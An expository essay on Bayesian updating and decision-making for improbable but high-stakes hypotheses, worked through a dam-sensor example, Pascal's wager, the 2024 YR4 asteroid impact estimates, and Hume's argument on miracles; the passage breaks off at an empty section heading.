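# Bayesian Reasoning About Unlikely but High-Stakes Hypotheses

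## Priors, evidence and expected value

Bayesian reasoning handles uncertainty by giving each hypothesis a probability between 0 and 1 and revising it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Decision theory then combines these probabilities with the value of each possible outcome to rank the available actions. This works without difficulty on most questions, but problems arise when a hypothesis is very improbable and would matter enormously if it were true, such as that an asteroid will hit a city or that eternal happiness awaits people who hold the right faith. In such cases a modest mistake about the probability can reverse the decision, and philosophers disagree about whether a small enough probability should influence anyone's actions at all.

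Bayesian reasoning is named after Thomas Bayes, a British clergyman whose *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* was published in 1763, after his death. The essay defines the probability of an event as the value of a claim that pays out only if the event happens, divided by the payout. If a ticket that pays $100 in case of rain is worth $30, the probability of rain is 0.3. The value of such a claim is therefore its payout multiplied by the probability of the event.

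### Updating on an alarm

Suppose a dam above a city has a one-in-a-million probability of being about to fail. This is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before a particular piece of evidence comes in. A sensor in the wall sounds an alarm in 99% of cases where failure is near and in 0.1% of cases where it is not. If the alarm sounds, how worried should the engineers be?

That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its negation:

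$$\underbrace{\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid E)}}_{\text{posterior odds}}=\underbrace{\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}}_{\text{prior odds}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not-}H)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

*H* is the hypothesis, *E* is the evidence, and the bar means "given". Bayes' rule states that *P(H | E)* = *P(H)* × *P(E | H)* / *P(E)*. The same equation holds with not-*H* in place of *H*. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels *P(E)* and gives the odds form of the rule.

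The prior odds of failure are 1 to 999,999. Multiplying them by 990 gives posterior odds of about 0.00099, so the posterior (the probability of failure after the evidence) is about one in a thousand. It is this low, even with a very good sensor, because so few dams are about to fail. Among a billion such dams, 1,000 are about to fail, and the sensor catches 990 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,999,000 sound dams, or about a million, so nearly all the alarms are false.

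People often read the 99% as the probability that the danger is real. They make the same mistake with much less extreme numbers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem*, 3% of a population use heroin, and a drug test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 23% chance of being a user.

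If a second sensor of the same quality also sounded, it would multiply the odds by 990 again and raise the probability of failure to about one half, provided the two sensors' errors are independent. If both sensors shared a faulty cable, the second alarm would add little evidence.

### From probability to action

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a failure would cost $10 billion, and that the engineers can eliminate the danger by lowering the reservoir, at a cost of $1 million. Before the alarm, the expected loss is a millionth of $10 billion, or $10,000, so the precaution isn't worth its price. The alarm raises the expected loss to about $9.9 million, which makes the precaution worthwhile. The precaution breaks even when the probability of failure is one in ten thousand, which is its cost divided by the loss.

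| Situation | Probability of failure | Expected loss | Lower the reservoir? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 | No |
| The sensor stays silent | about 1 in 100 million | about $100 | No |
| The alarm sounds | about 1 in 1,000 | about $9.9 million | Yes |
| The alarm sounds, but the false-alarm rate is 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | about $990,000 | No, narrowly |

In the last row, the sensor's false-alarm rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. That change is enough to reverse the decision, even though 1% still sounds low. A prior ten times smaller would also reverse it.

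The size of the loss enters only the second calculation. If the city were a thousand times richer, the probability after the alarm would still be about one in a thousand, because property prices don't affect the sensor or the concrete. But the expected loss would be $10 million even before the alarm, so the engineers should lower the reservoir without waiting for one. Raising the probability because the flood would be terrible counts the stakes twice, and lowering it because the precaution is expensive is the same mistake in the other direction.

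In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) examines two arguments for following expected value. One appeals to the long run. An authority that faced ten thousand independent alarms of this kind, and paid each time, would spend $10 billion and prevent about ten failures worth roughly $99 billion. But the argument depends on repetition, and Kosonen points out that it can turn against expected value. If the prize is so improbable that it will almost certainly never come up in all the rounds played, refusing the gamble will almost certainly turn out better.

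The other argument starts from conditions on rational preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four such conditions behaves as if maximizing expected utility, where utility measures how much the person values an outcome. Dollars are a poor measure of utility when a loss would ruin someone. This argument applies even to a gamble taken only once, but it requires all four conditions, and one of them, continuity, fails when a reward has infinite utility.

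### Where priors come from

A prior like the one-in-a-million figure can come from several sources. The least controversial is a base rate, the frequency of the event among similar cases, such as the 3% figure for heroin users. Theory can also provide a prior. For example, a model of how concrete cracks under load might give a probability of failure for a dam unlike any other. Simplicity is another guide, because every assumption added to a hypothesis must also be true, so an elaborate hypothesis can never be more probable than a part of it. People have to use judgement for whatever these sources leave open.

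The probability of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate because the observed rate is often zero. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* lists examples such as an airline that has never had a fatality. Using the airline's record alone would put the risk at zero, which is clearly too low. If we instead assume complete ignorance and treat every possible risk level as equally probable, the estimate after ten thousand safe flights is about one in ten thousand, which is far too high given other airlines' records. The paper recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" and building everything one knows into the prior.

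That paper grew out of the problem of estimating the false-positive rate of a medical test that had never come up positive, and the dam's sensor could raise the same problem. By a standard rule of thumb, after *n* trials without an event, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/*n*. It would take about 3,000 trials on sound dams without an alarm to support a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Three hundred would support only a rate below 1%, and at 1% the precaution is no longer worth buying.

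Bayesians disagree about how much room to leave for judgement in choosing a prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* distinguishes subjective Bayesians, who permit any prior that obeys the laws of probability, from objective Bayesians, who also require priors to be free from bias. The objective camp's best-known rule is to spread probability evenly over the possibilities when nothing favours one over another. A well-known weakness of this rule is that the result depends on how the possibilities are described. If we know only that a square's side measures between 1 and 4 centimetres, spreading probability evenly over lengths gives a one-in-three chance that the side is under 2 centimetres, while spreading it evenly over areas gives a one-in-five chance.

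Subjective Bayesians reply that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates, since people who share enough evidence should end up with similar probabilities. This is a reasonable answer for coin tosses and drug trials, but it is much weaker for an event that may happen once or never, because not enough evidence will accumulate in time and the estimate will still depend heavily on the prior.

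*Cromwell's Law*, from the Cambridge statisticians at Understanding Uncertainty, states the widely supported rule that nothing should be given a prior probability of 0 or 1 unless logic alone settles it. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible" that it was mistaken. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Lindley suggested keeping a probability of perhaps one in a million that the Moon is made of green cheese, since otherwise even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change one's mind.

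On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the dam's prior odds are about −6, the alarm adds almost exactly 3, and a probability of zero is at minus infinity. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* concludes that only infinitely strong evidence could move someone from a finite starting point to zero. By the same logic, no finite amount of evidence could raise a probability that starts at zero.

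Cromwell's rule has exceptions. If a coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1, with probability spread evenly, then the probability that it is exactly 0.5 is zero, and that does not seem irrational. The rule still seems right to most people for hypotheses about dams or gods, but it has an uncomfortable consequence. If every such hypothesis has a nonzero probability, a large enough reward or penalty can make any of them matter to a decision.

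### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal saw this in the seventeenth century, in notes that he never finished. Earlier philosophers had tried to prove that God exists. Pascal, in *Pensées*, conceded that "Reason can decide nothing here" and argued that belief was the better bet anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out the argument as a table, in which *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ stand for finite values:

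| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

Let *p* be the probability that God exists. Wagering for God has an expected value of *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁, where *f*₁ is the finite payoff if God does not exist. This expected value is infinite for any *p* above zero, while the expected value of wagering against God is finite. So if a rational person must set *p* above zero and maximize expected value, they must wager for God. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this argument "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory".

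Pascal's wager gives a reason to want to believe in God, but it does not make God's existence any more probable. Pascal knew that wanting to believe would not produce belief, so he advised unbelievers to act as if they already believed, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief followed.

Infinite losses also make evidence useless. If the dam's failure were infinitely bad, the expected loss would be infinite both before the test and after it, whether or not the alarm sounded, so the engineers would have no use for a sensor.

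The best-known reply is the many-gods objection. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. Later writers proposed other gods. James Cargile imagined, for each real number, a god who prefers contemplating that number to any other activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. If wagering and not wagering could each bring infinite reward or infinite punishment, the expected value of either choice is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

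Defenders answer that some gods are more probable than others. George Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expected value, one should pick the option most likely to yield it. Jeff Jordan would dismiss gods with no tradition behind them, and William Lycan and Schlesinger argued that a perfect being is the simplest hypothesis and so the most probable. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, grants that the objection is commonly thought decisive but disputes its ambitious version. These replies have some force, but if reason can rank the gods by probability, it can settle part of the question after all, and the wager starts to depend on the evidence that Pascal hoped to do without.

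The objection also applies to secular decisions. An improbable danger of not acting may be matched by an equally improbable danger of acting. Suppose that lowering the reservoir quickly had a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing down a sound dam. That would add about $10 million of expected loss and wipe out the benefit of the precaution. The engineers can make this calculation only because the losses are finite.

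Antony Duff and Alan Hájek argued that Pascal's wager does not single out any action, even if only one god is considered. A person could toss a coin and wager for God only on heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering outright. So does wagering only if a lottery ticket wins, or going out for a hamburger, as long as there is some chance of becoming a believer afterwards.

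A 0.9 chance of an infinite good is surely better than a 0.1 chance, but ordinary infinity cannot express this. Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that number systems which can express it tend to conflict with Pascal's own view that nothing can add to an infinite good. Infinite value also violates continuity, which requires that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. No gamble between salvation and $0 is exactly as good as $1, because any nonzero chance of salvation is better than the dollar and a zero chance is worse. An enormous finite reward avoids these technical problems but keeps most of the pressure to accept the gamble, as in the later story of Pascal's mugging, where a stranger promises a vast reward in return for a wallet.

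### Investigate, act or discount

A person facing an improbable but high-stakes hypothesis can investigate it further, act on it now, or discount it. Investigating often costs the least. The sensor test on the dam is worth up to about $8,900, even though it will almost certainly find nothing. Pascal's imagined opponent also wants to investigate, and asks whether there is a way of "seeing the faces of the cards". Pascal points him to Scripture, but holds that he has to bet in the meantime: "you must wager. It is not optional."

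Acting on a hypothesis makes sense, even without believing it, when the expected benefit outweighs the downsides and waiting would be dangerous or yield little new evidence. The engineers who lower the reservoir should still expect to learn afterwards that the dam was sound, at odds of about a thousand to one.

"Discounting" can mean lowering the probability itself, as an engineer does when she knows that the sensor misfires in wet weather. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. Decision theorists use "probability discounting" to mean a rule for making choices that treats any probability below some threshold as zero. The rule leaves the underlying belief unchanged, so later evidence can still raise a hypothesis above the threshold, which is impossible with a prior of zero. The threshold determines whether the engineers respond to the alarm. With a threshold of one in 100,000, they would ignore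 the dam before the alarm, however large the city below it, and respond once the alarm sounded. With a threshold of one in 500, they would ignore the alarm as well, leaving the city exposed to an expected loss of $9.9 million that spending $1 million would have removed.

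## Asteroid 2024 YR4: a small risk that rose and then vanished

For more than three weeks in early 2025, 2024 YR4, an asteroid big enough to destroy a city, had a greater than 1% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. Bayesian reasoning works about as well on this problem as on any other, because astronomers know the laws of motion and roughly how large their measurement errors are, the possible loss is finite, and new evidence arrived almost every night.

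### From discovery to the all-clear

An ATLAS survey telescope in Chile found asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth at about twice the Moon's distance. It orbits the Sun roughly once every four years, so it returns in 2028 and 2032. The impact probability had reached about 0.5% by 21 January 2025 and crossed 1% on 27 January, according to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, a slide deck from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (Farnocchia, 2025).

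The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of observers and modellers, has to issue a warning when an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth reaches 1%. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), dated 29 January, put the chance of impact at 1.3%, the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, and the reach of blast damage at up to 50 km from the impact site. The possible impact sites lay along a band from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia.

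| Date in 2025 | Probability of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| 21 January | about 0.5% |
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 6 February | 1.8% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

The 6 February figure comes from the European Space Agency (ESA). The 19 and 20 February figures come from Sky at Night Magazine's *Phew! 'City killer' asteroid won't hit our Moon after all*, and the peak and the last figure come from IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). NASA and ESA calculate the risk separately, and ESA's peak was slightly lower, at 2.8%. ESA (2025) still called it the highest impact probability ever reached by an asteroid larger than 30 metres.

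A full moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February, and when they resumed the asteroid had faded so much that astronomers increasingly needed the largest telescopes. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* reports that observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the estimated risk the day after it peaked. On 8 March, astronomers formally ruled out an impact in 2032 (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025, *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action*).

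Farnocchia's slides give an average interval of about 5,000 years between impacts by asteroids the size of 2024 YR4, so the chance of one in the eight years to the end of 2032 is ordinarily about 0.16%. The peak estimate of 3.1% for 2024 YR4 alone was about twenty times that.

### Why the probability climbs before it falls

To calculate an impact probability, astronomers can generate thousands of slightly different orbits that fit the observations and count how many end in a collision. The observations of 2024 YR4 determined the plane of its orbit well but left its position along the orbit uncertain. Its possible positions on 22 December 2032 therefore formed a long, thin line, which made the calculation nearly one-dimensional.

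Suppose this line is 1,000,000 km long, every point on it is equally probable, and the Earth, a target about 13,000 km wide, sits somewhere on it. The probability of impact is 13,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 1.3%. New observations then shorten the line to 420,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 13,000 divided by 420,000, or 3.1%, because the observations have eliminated 580,000 km of positions, all of them misses. If the Earth is no longer on the line, the probability is zero.

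This is an ordinary Bayesian update. The Earth is certain to remain on the shortened line if the asteroid is going to hit, and has about a 41% chance of remaining on it if the asteroid is going to miss. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.4, which raises the probability of impact from 1.3% to 3.1%.

The real risk did not drop to zero in one step, because positions near the middle of the line are more probable than positions near its ends. A bell curve describes this better. For a target much narrower than the curve, the probability of impact is approximately

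$$P \approx \frac{w}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\;e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where *w* is the width of the target, *σ* is the standard deviation of the asteroid's position, and *d* is the distance from the target to the centre of the curve. Better observations make *σ* smaller. If *d* stays the same, *P* rises until *σ* has shrunk to *d* and then falls, slowly at first and then very fast. From a peak of 3.1%, cutting *σ* to a half, a third and a quarter gives 1.4%, 0.17% and 0.007%. The published figures after the peak were 1.5%, 0.28% and 0.004%. The match is only rough, since each batch of observations also moved the centre of the curve.

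The same thing then happened with the Moon, which lay close to the line of the asteroid's remaining possible positions. NASA put the probability of a lunar impact at 1.7% in late February 2025, and further observations raised it to about 4%. In *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta from a 2032 Lunar Impact*, Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025) calculated 4.1%, based on 410 simulated asteroids that struck the Moon. An impact would not have threatened people on the ground, but debris thrown off the Moon could have damaged satellites.

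The formula reproduces this figure. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives a lunar target 2,630 km wide, with its middle about 9,800 km from the centre of the curve, and a standard deviation of 23,000 km. With these values, the formula gives 4.2%.

By then the asteroid was too faint for ground-based telescopes until 2028. The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) picked it up on 18 and 26 February 2026, in the faintest detection of a near-Earth object so far. Three independent analyses agreed on its position. The standard deviation fell from 23,000 km to 720 km, which put the edge of the lunar target about 28 standard deviations away. De Wit and colleagues predict that the asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km.

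### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

The published risk of impact rose from 1.3% to 1.8% to 3.1%. At that peak, the statistician Thomas Lumley predicted in *Low-flying rocks* (2025) that the probability would most likely keep rising for a while and then plunge to zero. Lumley also pointed out that the average of its possible future values should still equal its present value.

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the asteroid will hit, and let *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on be the possible results of tomorrow's observations, exactly one of which will occur. Weight each possible posterior by the probability of the result that would lead to it, and add them up:

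$$\sum_i P(E_i)\,P(H\mid E_i)=\sum_i P(H\text{ and }E_i)=P(H)$$

The middle sum covers every way in which *H* can be true, so it equals the prior. In the one-dimensional example, the Earth has a 42% chance of staying on the shortened line, which would raise the risk to 3.1%, and a 58% chance of falling off it, which would reduce the risk to zero. The weighted average is 1.3%, the same as the starting risk. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

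An estimate can be likely to rise without being too low. On 6 February ESA expected the risk figure to go on "first rising and then falling". Suppose that tonight's observations will shorten the line of possible positions by a tenth. The risk then has a 90% chance of rising from 1.3% to 1.44% and a 10% chance of dropping to zero, so the average of the possible results is still 1.3%. If astronomers expected the figure to be higher tomorrow *on average*, they would already have a reason to raise it today.

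The rule also limits how often a risk can climb. Let *r* be the chance that a risk now at 1.3% will ever reach 3.1%. Follow the figure until it first reaches 3.1% or, if it never does, until the observations end. Each update leaves the average unchanged, so the average of these final figures is still 1.3%. A fraction *r* of them are at least 3.1%, and none of the others can be below zero. Therefore

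$$1.3\% \geq r\times 3.1\%, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r\leq \frac{1.3}{3.1}\approx 42\%$$

By the same argument, the risk had at most a 13% chance of ever reaching 10%, and at most a 6.5% chance of reaching 20%. In its warning of 29 January, IAWN had said that the probability could rise to "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely drop below 1%. Farnocchia's simulations a few days later gave a worst case above 20% and a likely final value below 0.1%.

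The rise to 3.1% gave no reason to expect a further rise, because on 18 February the average of the possible later figures was also 3.1%. Among many asteroids that reach 3.1%, about one in 32 should hit. A single miss is almost no evidence that the figure was wrong, since a miss had a 97% chance of happening. This reasoning assumes a sound model of the measurement errors, and Vavilov, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting*, obtained probabilities from under 0.5% to 5% by weighting and filtering the same observations differently.

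### Choosing a prior for a new object

A prior can determine the conclusion when an object has been observed for only an hour, but it has little effect after weeks of observations. A few images taken within an hour show where the object is and how fast it is crossing the sky. They show very little about its distance or how fast it is approaching or receding, so a small rock nearby can look the same as a large one far away.

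Farnocchia, Chesley and Micheli (2015), in *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts*, deal with this by using a grid of possible distances and approach speeds. They weight each combination by its fit to the observations multiplied by its prior, then take the weighted average of the impact probabilities. Two of the three priors they tried are the uniform prior and the population prior. The uniform prior spreads probability evenly over distances and speeds. The population prior is a base rate from a model of the orbits and sizes of asteroids in the solar system.

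The third, Jeffreys' prior, gives most weight to the combinations where a small change in distance or speed would change the predicted observations most. (Formally, it is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix.) It is attractive because it gives the same result whichever variables describe the orbit. Spreading probability evenly does not, as the example of the square's side and area showed.

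The table shows the impact probabilities from the first three or four observations of four asteroids, assuming measurement errors of about half an arcsecond.

| Asteroid | What happened | Jeffreys' prior | Uniform prior | Population prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 TC3 | Hit the Earth | 63% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 2014 AA | Hit the Earth | 81% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 2015 CV | In the main asteroid belt | 0.85% | 1 in 210,000 | 1 in 1 million |
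| 2015 BU92 | In the main asteroid belt | 17% | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 3 billion |

Although Jeffreys' prior looks like the best of the three when judged only by the two asteroids that hit, Farnocchia and colleagues rejected it because it favours nearby orbits, which are the ones that can lead to an imminent impact. It favours them because the predicted observations are very sensitive to distance when an object is close and hardly sensitive when it is far away. The prior gave a 17% chance of impact to an object that was never near the Earth, and it ranked the true orbit of 2015 CV among the least probable 0.005% of the possibilities.

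More data soon made the choice of prior unimportant for the real impactors. After three more observations of 2008 TC3 within the next hour, all three priors gave an impact probability of practically 100%. But large errors in the first night's measurements of another asteroid, 2004 AS1, led to impact probabilities between 8% and 22%, although it was far away. The population prior gave the lowest figure because it assigned impacting orbits a low probability to begin with.

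Farnocchia and colleagues considered the population prior the most realistic, but they preferred the uniform one for spotting impactors. The population model rests on a limited sample, which is a good reason to distrust it. Small impactors might also have peculiar orbits that the model treats as too improbable. This second concern is partly about the harm of missing an impact, and a strict Bayesian would account for that harm in the decision rather than the prior, keeping the population prior and following up objects at a lower probability. The choice makes little practical difference, because an alarm at this stage leads only to more telescope time. They recommended prompt follow-up above one in a thousand, a level that new objects reached a few to several times a month.

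### What the thresholds triggered

The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which space agencies coordinate their response to asteroid threats, had agreed on thresholds with IAWN years earlier. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets out three:

| Response | Probability | Size | Time to impact | Did 2024 YR4 qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
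| IAWN issues a warning | above 1% | above 10 m | any | Yes |
| Space agencies start planning missions | above 1% | above 50 m | under 50 years | Possibly, at 40–90 m |
| Preparations on the ground begin | above 10% | above 20 m | under 20 years | No |

SMPAG describes the 1% level as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. Mission planning starts at a much lower probability than preparations on the ground, which makes sense because a spacecraft takes years to build and has to reach the asteroid well before the impact date, whereas an evacuation can wait until the impact site is known.

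IAWN issued its first notice on 29 January, and the United Nations passed it on to all member states. SMPAG met two days later, decided it was too early for immediate action, and postponed any recommendation on missions until late April or early May, unless the threat grew sooner. In March, JWST measured the asteroid's diameter at about 60 metres, which would have put it over the size limit, but by then the risk to the Earth was gone.

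These thresholds differ from probability discounting because astronomers did not treat the risk as zero while it was below 1%. At 0.5% they were already comparing calculations between centres and preparing for a rise. But the sharp threshold made small differences matter more than they should have. According to Farnocchia's slides, the three centres that calculate impact risks agreed on 23 January that their published figures could differ slightly but should all cross 1% at the same time.

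### What the observations were worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, compared with deciding now. Suppose an impact would cost $100 billion and a $1 billion mission would certainly prevent it. At a risk of 3.1%, the expected loss is $3.1 billion, so the mission is worth buying now. But if astronomers can find out within weeks whether the asteroid will hit, it's better to wait and pay for the mission only if it will. The expected cost of the mission then falls to 3.1% of $1 billion, or $31 million. The observations are therefore worth about $970 million, even though there is a roughly 97% chance they will show that no mission is needed.

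Waiting for more data works only when the delay does little harm, as was the case here with almost eight years left before the possible impact. In *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (Scientific American, 2025), Farnocchia said it was premature to talk seriously about deflection because further observations would probably rule out the impact. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4 during a Torino scale level* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 observing stations eventually contributed 504 observations.

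Old images can be as useful as new ones for ruling out an impact. The closest precedent for 2024 YR4 was Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres across, which in late 2004 had an estimated 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. It reached level 4 on the Torino Scale, which rates impact hazards from 0 to 10, while 2024 YR4 reached level 3. The alert for Apophis lasted only a few days because astronomers found archived images, taken three months before its discovery, that ruled out the 2029 impact.

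Micheli and colleagues searched the archives for 2024 YR4 too. Their most promising find was four frames from September 2016, which covered about 30% of the asteroid's possible positions at that date, including those that would lead to an impact in 2032. No asteroid was visible in them, but it would have been so faint that the telescope could easily have missed it.

How much an empty image should lower the estimated risk depends on how likely the frames were to reveal the asteroid. Suppose they had a 50% chance of revealing it if it was there. The probability of seeing nothing would then be 50% if the asteroid was going to hit and 85% if it was not. That likelihood ratio of about 0.59 would lower a risk of 1.3% to 0.8%, below the warning threshold. If the chance of revealing it was only 10%, the risk would stay at about 1.2%. The frames didn't meet the formal requirements for ruling out an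 impact. Those requirements were a sensible precaution, because the result depends strongly on a detection rate that nobody knew well. Farnocchia's slides recommend using such non-detections only as a last resort.

In *2024 YR4*, Deen and Lam (2026) later reported a possible sighting in other images from 2016. They calculated that the asteroid will pass 22,001 km from the Moon's centre, with an uncertainty of only 49 km, which agrees well with the JWST result. If observations in 2028 confirm the sighting, images that had been available for years could have ruled out a lunar impact without a space telescope.

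De Wit and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a smaller asteroid, about 10 metres across, had followed the same orbit. Telescopes would still have discovered it in December 2024. By early February, with the impact probability still above 1%, it would have been too faint to follow from the ground, and only JWST could have ruled out the impact.

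## Miracles and precognition: strong evidence for a claim with a tiny prior

Astronomers could trust the changing figures for 2024 YR4 because they knew roughly how large their measurement errors were. But the evidence for a miracle or a psychic power is usually somebody's report, and the main doubt is whether that person is mistaken or lying. The stakes can be as high as in Pascal's wager. Pascal sent his unbeliever to Scripture, where much of the evidence was testimony to miracles.

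### Hume's maxim

In "Of Miracles" (1748), the philosopher David Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports. If someone claimed to have seen a dead man come back to life, Hume would ask whether it was more likely that the witness was lying or mistaken, or that the event had really happened, and would "always reject the greater miracle".

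The rule works for the dam. A false alarm was a thousand times more probable than imminent failure, so one alarm should not convince the engineers that the dam is failing. Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, credits Hume with implicitly recognizing the mistake of ignoring base rates long before psychologists named it.

Hume also made a stronger claim, that uniform experience amounts to a "proof" against any miracle. John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), takes this to mean that an exception to a well-tested law of nature has a probability of zero, which breaks Cromwell's rule. Physicists have observed vast numbers of protons without seeing one decay, but they still spend money on experiments to look for decay, which would be a waste if past uniformity made the probability zero.

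Hume did not hold this position consistently. He was willing to believe in eight days of worldwide darkness if records and travellers' accounts from every country agreed that it had happened. But if all the historians of England had reported that Queen Elizabeth died and resumed her throne a month later, he would have concluded that her death was faked.

In *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, Vanderburgh (2005) defends Hume against Earman by arguing that Hume's idea of evidence was never mathematical. That may be right about Hume, but anyone who wants to know how much testimony is enough still has to do the arithmetic.

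### Why we believe a lottery result

Richard Price, the minister who got Bayes's essay published, replied to Hume in 1767. Price imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine uncommon stories, such as the birth of triplets. A reader who rejected all nine because newspaper errors are more common than triplets would be rejecting six true stories. Price also pointed out that any particular lottery result is very improbable beforehand, yet we believe an ordinary report of it.

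Millican combines the newspaper and the lottery in one example. A lottery has 1,000 tickets, and a careless clerk at the local paper records the winning number correctly 99% of the time. When the clerk makes a mistake, each of the other numbers is equally likely to appear. The paper reports that ticket 718 has won. On the natural reading of Hume's maxim, the ticket's holder should not believe the report, because the clerk is more likely to make a mistake (1%) than ticket 718 is to win (0.1%).

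The holder of ticket 718 should be 99% confident that it won. If 718 did not win, the paper would print it only if the clerk made a mistake and happened to pick 718 from the 999 wrong numbers. The probability of this is 1% divided by 999, or about one in 100,000. If 718 did win, the probability that the paper would print it is 99%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99,000, which turns prior odds of 1 to 999 into posterior odds of 99 to 1.

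The size of the lottery makes no difference. With *N* tickets and a clerk who is right with probability *r*,

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N-1}}_{\text{prior odds}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r}{(1-r)/(N-1)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}=\frac{r}{1-r}$$

A larger lottery makes each number less likely to win, but it also makes a false report less likely to name that number, and the two effects cancel exactly.

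They stop cancelling when false reports are more likely to name one number than others. Suppose the clerk owns ticket 718, and half of the clerk's false reports name it. The likelihood ratio falls from 99,000 to 198, and the probability that 718 really won falls from 99% to about 17%. Price saw this too. He would believe that number 1,500 came up first in a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, since people are more likely to invent a striking result.

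Price went too far in claiming that improbability alone never weakens honest testimony. Earman gives a counterexample based on work by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. An urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and a witness who misjudges colours one time in ten says that the ball drawn was white. Every mistake about a black ball produces the report "white", so the low chance of drawing white is not cancelled by a similarly low chance of falsely reporting it. The probability that the ball was white is only 1 in 112.

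According to Earman, whether miracles are more like the lottery or the urn depends on the case. Most false reports of miracles are not random picks from a huge list, because people tend to report the wonders their religion has taught them to expect. That makes miracles more like the urn, or like the lottery with a dishonest clerk.

In Millican's repaired version of Hume's maxim, testimony makes an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of *that very event* would be even less probable than the event. For ticket 718, the event has a probability of one in 1,000 and a false report has a probability of one in 100,000, so the report passes the test. For the dam, the event has a probability of one in a million and a false alarm has a probability of one in a thousand, so the alarm fails the test. The revised maxim follows from Bayes' rule as long as the event is less probable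 than a failure to report it if it did happen, which is a mild assumption when the event is very improbable. The maxim no longer gives a reason to dismiss miracle reports in general, because applying it requires an estimate of how often people would tell this particular story if it were false.

Mark Xu's *Strong evidence is common* (2021) applies the lottery point to everyday life. Before an introduction, the odds that a stranger's name is Mark Xu are perhaps one to a million. After hearing him say "Mark Xu", most people would happily bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows that name. The implied likelihood ratio from those two words is 20 million.

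Readers of Xu's post fairly objected that they would have been suspicious if he had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, although that name is also very improbable beforehand. The suspicion would be justified because jokers and impostors choose famous names far more often than they choose "Mark Xu". Another reader, Marcello Herreshoff, pointed out that if one person in 1,000 were an identity thief with a perfect forgery, no inspection of driving licences could make anyone more than 99.9% sure of a name. It is often easy to raise a hypothesis from one in a million to "probably true" and very hard to go much further.

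### Many witnesses, one mistake

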